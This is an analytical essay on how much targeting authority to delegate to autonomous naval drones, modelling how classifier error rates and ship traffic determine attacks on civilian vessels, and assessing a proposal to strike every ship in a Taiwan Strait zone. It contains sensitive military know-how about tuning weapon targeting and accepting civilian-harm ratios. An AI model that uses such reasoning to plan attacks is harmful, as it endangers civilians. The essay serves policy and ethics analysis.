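# How much authority to give autonomous weapons at sea: telling enemy ships from civilian ones, and the harm accepted when they err

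## What is delegated to an autonomous weapon at sea

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had simple ones for decades, such as naval mines and close-in guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Newer designs include aerial drones, uncrewed boats and submersibles that can travel a long way, search an area for ships and attack those that fit a stored description. Nobody picks out the individual ship at the time of the attack, so whoever launches such a weapon must decide beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long, and how much risk to civilian ships is acceptable.

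Suppose an invasion fleet is crossing a strait. Most of the ships are landing ships and their escorts, but there are also some fishing boats, a ferry heading for port, and a few neutral-flagged merchant ships that have not left the area. A defending commander has forty attack drones, each of which flies into its target and explodes, and expects the enemy to jam the radio link soon after launch. Once that happens, nobody on shore can watch the drones' video or call them back. The commander can keep them on the ground, send them against particular ships that reconnaissance has already found, or send them to search the strait and attack what they find.

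### Who picks the target

Jamming rules out remote control, because the operator needs a working link until the end to watch the drone's video and decide on each attack. This is true even if software helps to steer or marks likely targets on the screen.

Some drones can lose their link to the operator late in the flight and still strike the target that a person chose. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). This kind of software takes over the steering, but a person still chooses the target. This is why Outlook India cautioned in its 2026 survey of the field that resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone autonomous.

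Operators delegate the choice of target to an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as one that homes in on a chosen ship by itself, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one, though none is universally accepted. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the Directive within 90 days; the definitions here are from the January 2023 text.

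The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and wants a treaty on these weapons, defines them in nearly the same way but also describes how they work. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that a person activates the weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings, and a match with a general "target profile" triggers the attack. For a ship, the profile might combine length, radar return, engine heat, speed and heading. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Mines meet the ICRC's definition, but the Pentagon expressly excludes them from its Directive. Because a match triggers the attack, the person operating the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

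Choosing a group of ships falls between choosing a single ship and letting the weapon search freely. Under the Directive, an operator can select "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. A general class or type of target, such as all landing ships, does not count as a selection. But a chosen group can move before the weapon reaches it. Suppose the commander picks six landing ships sailing together 150 kilometres away, and the drones fly at 200 kilometres an hour. They arrive after 45 minutes, by which time a ship making 15 knots has covered about 21 kilometres in a direction that nobody on shore can be sure of. It could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 1,400 square kilometres, along with any other ships that have entered that circle. Just Security raises the same difficulty on land, with a tank formation that breaks up before a swarm of drones reaches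 it, and finds it uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a human has barely chosen the target, and the weapon is in practice autonomous, whatever its official category.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act, Just Security concludes. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final call on each target. On the natural reading of U.S. policy, the article adds, the American military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though projects such as Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce one. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026 without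 publishing it, accepts that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A reported Russian strike in July 2026 shows how people and software can share the choice of target. Operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and software on board apparently picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Three civilians died. Outlook India takes the account from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and an examination of the wreckage. Russia has not confirmed it.

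### What the order has to settle

The scope of authority is the set of limits, fixed before launch, on what a weapon may attack. Armed forces have long delegated to people in a similar way. Under mission command, a practice that Hepworth and colleagues trace to the Prussian army, a superior states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and the subordinate decides the rest. If the orders do not cover a case, the subordinate can guess what the superior would have wanted. A drone out of radio contact has only its software and its limits, so these must handle some of the cases that a captain would settle by common sense.

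A commander can set each of these limits separately. The ICRC (2026) wants any new treaty to restrict the types of target, the duration, scale and geographic scope of an operation, and the situations of use, and to require supervision and a means of deactivation, with self-destruction where necessary. Here are two possible orders for the same forty drones:

| Limit | Narrow order | Wide order |
|---|---|---|
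| Target types | Two classes of landing ship, by radar profile | Any vessel longer than 50 metres |
| Area | A box 10 kilometres square off the landing beach | The whole strait |
| Duration | One hour from launch | Two days, in successive launches |
| Number of attacks | Ten | Forty |
| Conditions for stopping | Dive into the sea if the match is doubtful, navigation fails or time runs out | Stop only on a recall signal |

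A clock can enforce the time limit, and the number of drones launched caps the number of attacks, however badly the drones recognise ships. The area limit needs reliable navigation, which jamming can disrupt. The limit on target types depends on the weapon's discrimination, its ability to tell lawful targets from civilian ships and other protected objects. A tight limit of one kind can make up for a loose limit of another. An order to attack any large vessel inside the small box for an hour may well endanger fewer civilians than an order to attack only landing ships across the whole strait for two days.

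Stopping conditions matter most when the weapon has lost its link to the operator. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, the Directive requires it to break off or get further input from the operator. When the enemy is jamming the link, the weapon can only break off, and the recall signal in the wide order is almost useless. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, the ethicists Sparrow and Lucas (2016) cite an older rule of the same kind, the prohibition in international law on using drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour.

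Current practice is much closer to the narrow order. The ICRC reports that militaries generally use autonomous weapons against plainly military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. In 2021 the ICRC suggested a legal rule confining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which include warships but not merchant ships that happen to be carrying troops. A drone searching the jammed strait would have civilian ships around it and no supervisor.

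### Three ways to harm civilians

The drones could kill civilians in the strait in three ways. A drone could class the ferry as a landing ship and fly into it. This is a misattack, an attack on a civilian ship that the weapon took for an enemy ship. A drone could also correctly identify a landing ship but go off course under gunfire and hit a fishing boat beyond it. Or it could strike the landing ship as intended, and the explosion could kill people on a boat alongside. The harm in the last two cases is called incidental harm, because the drone was attacking a real military target.

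How much authority to give an autonomous weapon is mainly a question about attacks on the wrong target. A remotely piloted drone can also miss, and its warhead has the same blast, but delegating the choice of target means that the weapon identifies ships instead of a person. Better steering does not correct identification errors, because a drone that mistakes a ferry for a landing ship will steer accurately into the ferry.

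The Pentagon uses one term, "unintended engagement", for both force against anything that commanders did not mean to target and unacceptable levels of collateral damage around a real target. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, minimising failures means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the objectives of the mission. It does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking. The Directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

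### How the sea differs from land

Sparrow and Lucas thought that if robots ever became able to tell military from civilian targets in any kind of war, it would be in war on and under the sea. There are few bystanders at sea. A ship is a large object against a fairly plain background, and radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras and laser sensors distinguish targets on land. Soldiers can also hide among civilians far more easily than a warship can hide among merchant ships.

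This argument is strong for the open ocean and stronger for hunting submarines, because civilian submarines are rare and keep mostly to oil rigs and undersea cables. It is weaker in a strait, where warships, ferries and fishing boats share the same narrow water. Sparrow and Lucas also list cases that are hard anywhere at sea. A neutral country's frigate may be similar in size and class to the enemy's, so the weapon has to identify nationality as well as type. A merchant ship carrying enemy troops may be a lawful target, yet look identical to one carrying grain. A drone cannot stop and search a merchant ship, as the crew of a patrol vessel can.

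Neutral shipping has no close counterpart on land. Countries depend on seaborne trade and keep trading during other countries' wars, and the high seas belong to no one. The sea also has few landmarks to show where one side's area ends, so civilians and combatants are less clearly separated than on land. Two measures partly make up for this. Many ships report their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), though a crew can switch the signal off or falsify it. A country at war may also declare an area of sea closed and warn other ships to avoid it, which is called an exclusion zone.

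Sparrow and Lucas think that even accurate weapons could disrupt trade if shipowners refused to sail where such weapons were known to operate. This would harm neutral countries even if no drone ever hit a merchant ship.

An attack on a ship nearly always endangers everyone aboard, so a single error may kill the four people on a fishing boat or several hundred on a ferry. Those who survive the explosion may then drown. Seafarers have a long-standing duty to rescue people in the water, including enemies, when they can do so safely, but an exploding drone cannot rescue anyone.

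A ship can also surrender, or be too badly damaged to pose a threat, between the weapon's launch and its attack. Sparrow and Lucas regard the destruction of a ship that surrenders after a submarine has fired its torpedo as a tragedy, not a crime, and they would say the same of an autonomous weapon if its user did not know of the surrender. They become doubtful when the delay lasts days instead of hours. Delay also matters for civilian traffic, because a commander who has checked that an area is clear of ferries knows only that it was clear at launch.

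The American CAPTOR mine, in service in various versions since 1979, is the closest thing to a track record for autonomous weapons at sea. Moored to the seabed, it detects the sound of an enemy submarine and releases a torpedo without human approval. It has caused no great international outcry, and Sparrow and Lucas consider whether that shows the world will tolerate autonomous weapons in open waters. They give three reasons for caution: CAPTOR stays in one place, it attacks submarines and so gives surface crews little to fear, and as of 2016 it had killed no noncombatants. The commander's drones would roam the strait and attack surface ships, and they have no such record.

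## How error rates and ship traffic determine how many civilian ships are attacked

A drone that seldom mistakes a civilian ship for an enemy will still attack many civilian ships if it meets enough of them. The drone's hit rate, h, is the share of enemy ships it encounters that it correctly classes as enemy, whether or not the warhead then strikes. Its false-attack rate, f, is the share of civilian ships it encounters that it wrongly classes as enemy. The base rate, b, is the share of all ships in the drone's area that are enemy ships.

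Suppose drones meet every ship in the area once and attack each one they class as enemy. Enemy ships make up a share b of the traffic and the drones attack a fraction h of them, so correct attacks amount to bh of all ships. Civilian ships make up the remaining 1 − b and the drones attack a fraction f of those, which adds (1 − b)f. The correct-attack share, q, is the share of attacked ships that really are enemy:

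q = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The denominator is the chance that a drone classes a random ship as enemy. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the same expression for an autonomous weapon that must distinguish targets from things that resemble them. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives an equivalent fraction for weapons that search an area alone, with the densities of targets and false targets in place of b and 1 − b.

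In an invented example, the drones have a hit rate of 90% and a false-attack rate of 2%. The strait contains 40 enemy ships and 960 civilian ones, so b, the enemy share of ships, is 4%. The drones attack 36 of the enemy ships and about 19 of the civilian ones, so q, the share of attacks that fall on enemy ships, is about 65%. Roughly one attack in three falls on a civilian ship, although the drones class 98% of civilian ships correctly.

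Suppose the commander confines the same drones to a box around the invasion fleet, with the same 40 enemy ships but only 10 civilian ones. They again attack 36 enemy ships, but on average only 0.2 civilian ships, or one every five operations. The correct-attack share is over 99%, although the drones are no better at telling enemy ships from civilian ones than before.

Attacking 55 ships across the strait would take 55 drones, but the commander has only 40. At a q of 65%, 40 attacks would fall on about 26 enemy ships and 14 civilian ones. Because the supply of drones is limited, each attack on a civilian ship also uses up a drone that could have gone on to find a landing ship. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) treats this loss as the distinctive feature of such weapons.

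When the base rate of enemy targets is very low, a sizeable share of a system's attacks can be mistaken even if it almost never errs. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and allied forces deployed about 60 units of Patriot, a ground-based missile system, to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three aircrew died. That is about one mistaken firing per 20,000 sorties. If each incident counts as one attack, the correct-attack share was nine in eleven, or 82%.

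The victims were military aircrew. The Defense Science Board blamed a combination of failures, including poor electronic identification and a largely automatic operating procedure that was badly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the U.S. Army has since stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has that mode.

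### When an attack is worth the risk

Whether a q of 65% is good enough depends on what the commander thinks is at stake. Let V be the value of attacking an enemy ship, compared with letting it pass, and C the cost of attacking a civilian ship, compared with leaving it alone. If a ship has a probability q of being an enemy, attacking it gains V with probability q and costs C with probability 1 − q. The attack is worthwhile on average if qV is greater than (1 − q)C. Rearranging gives the attack threshold, the lowest probability at which attacking is worthwhile:

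q* = C / (C + V)

If a commander thinks attacking a civilian ship is exactly as bad as attacking an enemy ship is good, the threshold is 50%, and even the search of the whole strait meets it. If C is nine times V, the threshold is 90%, which only the search of the box meets. In units of V, searching the strait then gains 36 from attacks on enemy ships and loses 173 from attacks on civilian ones, while searching the box gains 36 and loses 1.8. Searching the box would stop being worthwhile only if the commander thought attacking a civilian ship was more than 180 times as bad as attacking an enemy ship is good.

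How accurate would the drones have to be to make the strait acceptable? Setting q equal to q* and solving for f gives

f = h × b/(1 − b) × V/C

which here is 0.9 × 40/960 × 1/9, or about 0.42%. The drones would have to make almost five times fewer errors on civilian ships, with no loss of hits, and the commander would need enough trials to show that they did.

The same condition can also describe how strong the evidence about a single ship must be. In signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer apply to autonomous weapons, the best rule is to attack when an enemy ship is at least (1 − b)/b × C/V times as likely as a civilian ship to produce the sensor reading. In the strait, where there are 24 civilian ships for each enemy ship and C is nine times V, this threshold is 216. In the box, it is 2.25. The drones class 90% of enemy ships and 2% of civilian ships as enemy, so a real enemy ship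 is 45 times as likely to be classed that way. This is well above the threshold in the box but far below the one in the strait.

### A smaller area or a better classifier

The expected number of misattacks is the number of civilian ships the drones meet multiplied by f. Halving either number halves the expected misattacks, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to change. Moving from the strait to the box cuts the number of civilian ships the drones meet by a factor of 96. To get the same reduction from better recognition alone, engineers would have to cut f from 2% to about 0.02%.

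Jacques makes the same point with false attacks per square kilometre, which he calculates by multiplying the density of objects that could be mistaken for the target by the chance of error at each. A weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. He also gives each type of object its own error rate, so f is an average over the objects in the area. If the drones mostly mistake ferries for landing ships, leaving the ferry route out of the box lowers both f and the number of civilian ships in it, while drawing the box around a ferry port could raise f.

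With a smaller area, the drones would not attack the enemy ships outside it. If the area contained only 20 of the 40 enemy ships, the drones would attack 18 of them and still only 0.2 civilian ships.

Limiting false attacks also lowers the chance of attacking the enemy, by an amount that depends on how well the commander knows where the enemy is. Kish and colleagues model a weapon that searches outwards in circles from the reported position of a single target, with false targets scattered all around. The search extends to ten times the standard error of the reported position. At the best setting, the weapon has a 61.5% chance of attacking the target and a 38.5% chance of attacking something else first. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 20% and keeps one setting for the whole search, the chance of attacking the target falls to 5.7%.

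Most of that loss comes from searching places where the target is unlikely to be. A circle with a fifth of the radius has 4% of the area, but the target is inside it about 86% of the time. If the weapon searches only this smaller circle, Kish and colleagues' formulas give about a 55% chance of attacking the target under the same 20% cap. Kish and colleagues get a similar result by letting the weapon turn its sensor off partway out.

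Their target stands still, but a fleet keeps moving while the drones are in flight. Faster drones or a closer launch point would shrink the search area and so reduce mistaken attacks, even with the same recognition software.

### A stricter setting

A commander who must search the whole strait could instead require a closer match before the drones attack. Recognition software typically gives each ship a score, and the drone attacks if the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold lowers f, but it also lowers h, because some real landing ships then score too low to be attacked.

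Kish and colleagues calculate this trade-off for an expendable weapon searching for one target among an average of 25 false targets. With no limit on false attacks, the best setting has a hit rate of 72%, which gives the weapon a 53.5% chance of attacking the target and a 31.8% chance of attacking a false one. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 20%, the hit rate falls to 56% and the chance of attacking the target falls to 48.3%. The chance that the weapon attacks nothing rises from 15% to about 32%. In this case, the cap prevents more than a third of the false attacks and about a tenth of the correct ones.

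Even a planner who cared nothing for the false targets would not choose the loosest setting, because the weapon would too often be used up on one of them before reaching the real target. When Kish and colleagues let the setting vary during the flight and put no limit on false attacks, the best schedule grew steadily looser, until near the end the weapon attacked anything it met. They call this a "go for broke" tactic, and it arises because their calculation gives no value to an unused weapon. Varying the setting in this case gained at most 3.4% over a constant one, a small benefit given that it makes the drone more likely to attack false targets late in its flight.

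To apply this to the strait, one needs to know how fast h falls as f does. Kish and colleagues use the curve f = h / (h + c(1 − h)), where c measures the quality of the sensor and its software. A value of 1 is no better than guessing, and they assume 100. The drones in the example are better than that, with a c of about 441. If they follow the same kind of curve, the options compare as follows, still with invented numbers:

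| Option | h | f | Enemy ships attacked | Civilian ships attacked | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strait, original setting | 90% | 2% | 36 | 19 | 65% |
| Whole strait, better classifier | 90% | 0.42% | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Whole strait, stricter setting | 51% | 0.24% | 20 | 2.3 | 90% |
| Box with all 40 enemy ships | 90% | 2% | 36 | 0.2 | over 99% |
| Box with 20 of the enemy ships | 90% | 2% | 18 | 0.2 | 99% |

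The stricter setting reaches the threshold but loses 16 of the 36 correct attacks. A box containing only half the fleet loses about as many correct attacks and endangers a tenth as many civilian ships.

Reaching a q of 90% in this way also gains the commander nothing overall, because at the threshold the losses exactly cancel the gains. The 90% is an average over ships attacked on strong evidence and ships that only just passed, which on this curve have about an 82% chance of being enemy. The commander should spare the ships that only just passed, because the threshold applies to each ship as well as to the average. The best setting for the strait is therefore stricter still. At that setting, the drones would attack about 12 enemy ships and one civilian ship, for a net gain worth fewer than four enemy ships, compared with 34 for the full box at its original setting.

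Observing a ship for longer can improve both rates at once. *Search for a Malevolent Needle in a Benign Haystack*, by Gaver, Glazebrook and Jacobs, models a patrol searching for one hostile person, vehicle or ship among many harmless ones, and assumes that spending more time on each one raises the chance of classifying it correctly. A drone can also circle an unidentified ship, but circling uses fuel and gives any gunners aboard more time to shoot the drone down.

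### Many drones and the errors they share

So far we have assumed that each ship meets only one drone. With 40 drones in a small area, a civilian ship may meet many. If it meets 20, and each has an independent 2% chance of mistaking it for an enemy, the chance that all 20 classify it correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 33%.

Repeated encounters take away some of the advantage of the box. If each of its 10 civilian ships met 20 drones, the drones would misclassify about three of the ships at least once, compared with 0.2 if each ship met only one drone. The same problem arose with Patriot in Iraq, where some 60 units could each observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. A commander who shrinks the area should consider sending fewer drones, or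 launching them in small groups and pausing between launches to see what remains.

The 33% figure is right only if the drones err independently. Drones of one model run the same software and compare ships with the same stored profile, so if one mistakes a ferry for a landing ship, the others may too. If the errors are completely shared, a civilian ship that meets 20 drones has only a 2% chance of being misclassified, but if it is, all 20 drones misclassify it. The average is 0.4 misclassifications per ship either way. Shared errors affect fewer ships, but those ships are much less likely to survive.

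Errors may also fall on one kind of ship. An f of 2% across 960 civilian ships could mean that every ship has a small chance of being misclassified, or that the drones attack all 19 ferries of one design and no other civilian ships. In the first case, mistaken attacks occur at a fairly steady rate. In the second, a commander could fight several operations without any mistaken attacks and then sink a whole ferry service in a day. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) regards this risk as a basic difference between autonomous weapons and those that need a person to approve each attack. If every weapon of a type has the same fault, large numbers can fail at once before anyone can stop them.

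Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared errors, and Jacques gives an example. Suppose the chance that a weapon mistakes a harmless object for a target is 5% for 60% of the harmless objects in an area, 10% for another 10% of them and 20% for the remaining 30%. The average error rate is 10%. But if one weapon has already mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably one of the more confusing ones, and a second weapon has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake.

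Shared errors matter most when the commander relies on a second drone as a check. Suppose two drones must both classify a ship as an enemy before either attacks it. If their errors are independent, both rates are squared, so h falls from 90% to 81% and f from 2% to 0.04%. Across the whole strait, the drones would attack about 32 enemy ships and 0.4 civilian ships, for a q of almost 99%. This is a much better trade-off than the stricter setting gives. If the errors are completely shared, the second drone always gives the same classification as the first, and q stays at 65%.

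Jacques simulated pairs of weapons that searched for a single target and attacked together once they agreed. Where false attacks were common, requiring agreement raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%, because the weapons were no longer wasted on the wrong objects. Where false attacks were rare and the warheads powerful, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the pair rejected more real targets. These figures assume independent errors. To make errors less alike, Jacques suggests sending the weapons along separate paths so that they see each object from different angles. Two drones with different sensors should do even better. But the drones would have to communicate to check each other, and the enemy may be jamming that link too.

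### What the formulas leave out

The formulas do not determine who chooses C and V. In *Cutting the Cord*, Trsek (2014), a U.S. Air Force officer, proposes that political leaders or commanders set the required confidence for each type of target and remain responsible for errors. Kish and colleagues leave their cap on false attacks to "the designer or mission planner", but Douer and Meyer point out that designers and operators may value the outcomes differently. A designer who thought C was one and a half times V would program a threshold of 60%, which the search of the strait would meet. A commander who thought the threshold should be 90% might never learn that the software used 60%.

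A single value of C also assigns the same harm to an attack on a fishing boat as to one on a crowded ferry. An attack on a neutral merchant ship might bring its country into the war, and Scharre lists unintended escalation among the possible results when autonomous weapons fail. The first such attack could do more harm than the next five together, so multiplying C by the number of ships attacked may badly misstate the total harm.

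Enemy ships that get through are easy to overlook, because q counts only the ships the drones attack. A drone force that sank one landing ship and spared everything else would have a perfect q while the other 39 reached the beach. V is supposed to include the harm of letting a ship pass, but that harm changes during a battle. It may be greatest for the ship carrying the last troops needed to hold the beach, and it is small for a ship that shore artillery would have sunk anyway. Trsek warns that demanding perfect discrimination may mean failing the mission.

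Finally, the formulas apply only if this trade is permissible at all. Setting C at nine times V means being willing to attack one civilian ship for every nine enemy ships. Someone who thinks the law forbids knowingly accepting such a rate, or that a person must judge each target, will also reject the order for the box, even if q is over 99%.

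## The case for attacking every ship in a closed zone

If nearly every ship in an area is an enemy ship, a drone hardly needs to tell ships apart. A commander could warn civilian ships to leave, wait until an invasion fleet enters, and let the drones attack whatever they find. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, propose something close to this for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion.

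A drone that attacks every ship it meets has a hit rate and a false-attack rate of 100%, so the share of its attacks that are correct equals the enemy share of the ships it meets. Civilian ships are safe from it only if they are outside the closed zone.

### The four layers

The name "hellscape" comes from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific. In June 2024 he said he intended "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to give other forces time to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Taiwan can launch cheap, short-range drones from its own coast, while American forces based elsewhere would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so there would be fewer of them.

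They assume China would jam communications and GPS. The attacks would start once the fleet began to cross the strait, which is about 170 kilometres wide, and grow denser towards the shore.

| Layer | Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | What selects the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Mostly the weapon's own sensors, which accept any ship |
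| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, and attack drones in salvos of 15 to 20 | Mines catch what passes; salvos go to columns of landing craft |
| Final run | Last 5 km | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Soldiers who can see the ships |
| Beach | Shoreline | Small drones, missiles, land mines | Soldiers who can see the ships |

The weapons therefore have the widest authority where they are farthest from their operators. Landing craft would cross the last five kilometres to shore in about ten minutes, in waves of about 20, and soldiers on shore could pick out individual craft by eye.

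In the outer layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell prefer "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan" to targeting the most valuable ones. Singling out amphibious ships and destroyers would require real-time tracking and long-range communications, and they think Taiwan should not count on having either. Taiwan needs only a rough position, speed and heading to find the fleet as a whole. High-altitude drones, balloons or small underwater drones that send brief messages could supply this information.

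Ukrainian drones often use cameras and recognition software for the last part of the flight. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work at sea and want a small radar that would lock on to any ship. They allow for slightly more selective targeting underwater, where a drone could let the first few ships pass or match a ship's sound or magnetic field to a stored signature.

The only civilian vessels in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan are part of the Chinese force, either requisitioned ships carrying troops and supplies or militia boats screening the fleet. They do not discuss neutral ships, mistaken attacks, warnings to shipping or the law. They also do not propose publicly closing the area, so anyone defending the plan against the charge of recklessness has to add that proposal.

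### Ten ships from 150 weapons

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that one raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The Harpoons would fly without GPS or updates on the target's position. The estimate multiplies the number of weapons by four assumed probabilities:

| Assumption | Drones | Harpoons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired | 100 | 50 |
| Weapon works | 50% | 90% |
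| It gets through and hits | 50% | 50% |
| It hits a ship that no other weapon has hit | 50% | 50% |
| The hit disables or sinks the ship | 20% | 70% |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | 7.9 |

They call this a basic calculation, and the probabilities are their own estimates, not test results. If the chance of getting through were 25% instead of 50%, the raid would damage about five ships.

None of the four probabilities concerns whether the ship is an enemy. On these assumptions, the weapons hit about 24 different ships and disable or sink ten of them. If one ship in ten were civilian and every ship was equally likely to be hit, the raid would hit two or three civilian ships and disable or sink one. The true figure could be higher, because the assumed chance of a weapon getting through allows for the fleet's air defences, which a ferry doesn't have.

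Being unable to tell ships apart also makes the weapons less effective militarily. If a fifth of the fleet were landing ships, only about two of the ten damaged ships would be landing ships. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Pettyjohn and Campbell call for larger salvos or repeated waves. The 400 Harpoons with shore launchers that the United States approved for sale to Taiwan in 2020 would be enough for eight such raids. Drones alone would damage ten ships for every 400 launched.

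### The argument in four steps

The case for attacking every ship rests on four premises:

1. Few civilian ships remain in an invasion corridor.
2. Most ships in the fleet serve the invasion, including those that look civilian.
3. Choosing among them takes communication links that the enemy will cut.
4. If the defence fails, Taiwan may cease to exist as a self-governing country.

Pettyjohn and Campbell argue for the last three. They leave the first unstated, although for civilians it matters most.

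The second premise is plausible. By one estimate, China's navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, and an invasion would need several times as many. China would have to fill the gap with merchant ships, though most of these could come in only after the first troops had secured a beach or a port. The naval historian Alexander Clarke told The Washington Times (2026) that China might also use fishing trawlers to clear mines, since it would rather lose a trawler than a warship.

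The third premise is weaker. A jammed drone can still check ships against a stored profile, as Pettyjohn and Campbell's own underwater drones might. In *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian drone-boat operators, Semenchenko, Carpenter and colleagues also expect direct control to fail at times and recommend pre-programmed missions for when it does. Yet they want the boats to concentrate on the supply line between ship and shore, and on large vessels unloading in port, where damage would delay the invasion most. So the premise holds only if the weapon's onboard recognition is too poor to be useful, which depends more on sensors and disguise than on jamming.

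The high stakes in the fourth premise make attacking an enemy ship more valuable, which lowers the attack threshold. But they also make it worse to waste a drone on a militia boat, so they are a reason to accept more risk to civilians only if attacking every ship stops more of the invasion.

### How empty a strait becomes

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is a recent test of the first premise. About 140 vessels a day crossed it before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, according to EconoFact's *Has the number of trading ships officially crossing the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On the first day of the war, 92 still crossed, according to S&P Global's *Hormuz traffic rises to near-wartime high of 78 ships*. A week later, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a multinational naval advisory group, could confirm only two commercial crossings in 24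 hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Is at Near-Total Halt, JMIC Says* (2026).

Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stayed low but never stopped. International Monetary Fund data show 532 ships crossing between 28 February and 17 May, or just under seven a day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Strait of Hormuz traffic plunges 95% since start of US-Iran war* (2026). After a truce in mid-June, the daily count rose to 78. The truce collapsed on 8 July, but many ships kept sailing. Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'* reports that UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British centre that tracks shipping, counted 325 crossings in a week in early November, or about 46 a day. It also reports that at least 11 ships were attacked in and around the strait in a single week, and three of them sank.

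What matters to a drone is how many ships are in its area at once. A ship making 12 knots needs about 3.6 hours to cross a zone 80 kilometres long, so the average number present is the number of daily crossings times 0.15. Put the 40 enemy ships of the earlier example in that zone, with drones that attack any ship:

| Civilian traffic as at Hormuz | Crossings a day | Civilian ships present | Correct-attack share |
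|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 140 | 21 | 66% |
| Early November 2026 | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| 28 February to 17 May 2026 | 7 | 1 | 98% |

Only the emptiest period meets the 90% threshold from the earlier example, so the first premise can be true in some weeks of a war but not in others.

The table probably understates the number of civilians. The Monetary Fund's data cover trading ships but leave out fishing boats and support craft, which made up about a quarter of the traffic before the war. The data also omit ships that cannot leave, because only crossings are counted. In late August, about 500 ships and 6,000 sailors were still stuck in the Gulf, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and a closed zone that included their anchorages would expose them to attack.

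Many crews also stop reporting where they are. Al-Monitor reports that trackers could not confirm the route of two-thirds of the ships that crossed after 8 July, compared with under 1% before the war, because of switched-off AIS transponders, jamming and missing satellite images. In the week when UKMTO counted 46 crossings a day, independent tracking showed between a few and about a dozen. A commander relying on the lower count would think the zone much emptier than it was.

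The ships that stay in a closed zone differ from the usual traffic. Nearly 60% of the ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz on 2 July had links to Iran, according to S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz vessel transits drop to four-day low July 2* (2026). Ships remaining near Taiwan might likewise be mostly Chinese, which could reduce the danger to neutral countries but would not make the ships part of the invasion.

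The Taiwan Strait would probably empty faster than Hormuz. Ships can sail east of Taiwan instead, whereas the Gulf has no other exit. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to bombard Taiwan with thousands of missiles and air strikes before its fleet crosses. If that took a week, most passing merchant ships would have time to leave, though ships caught in Taiwan's western ports might not.

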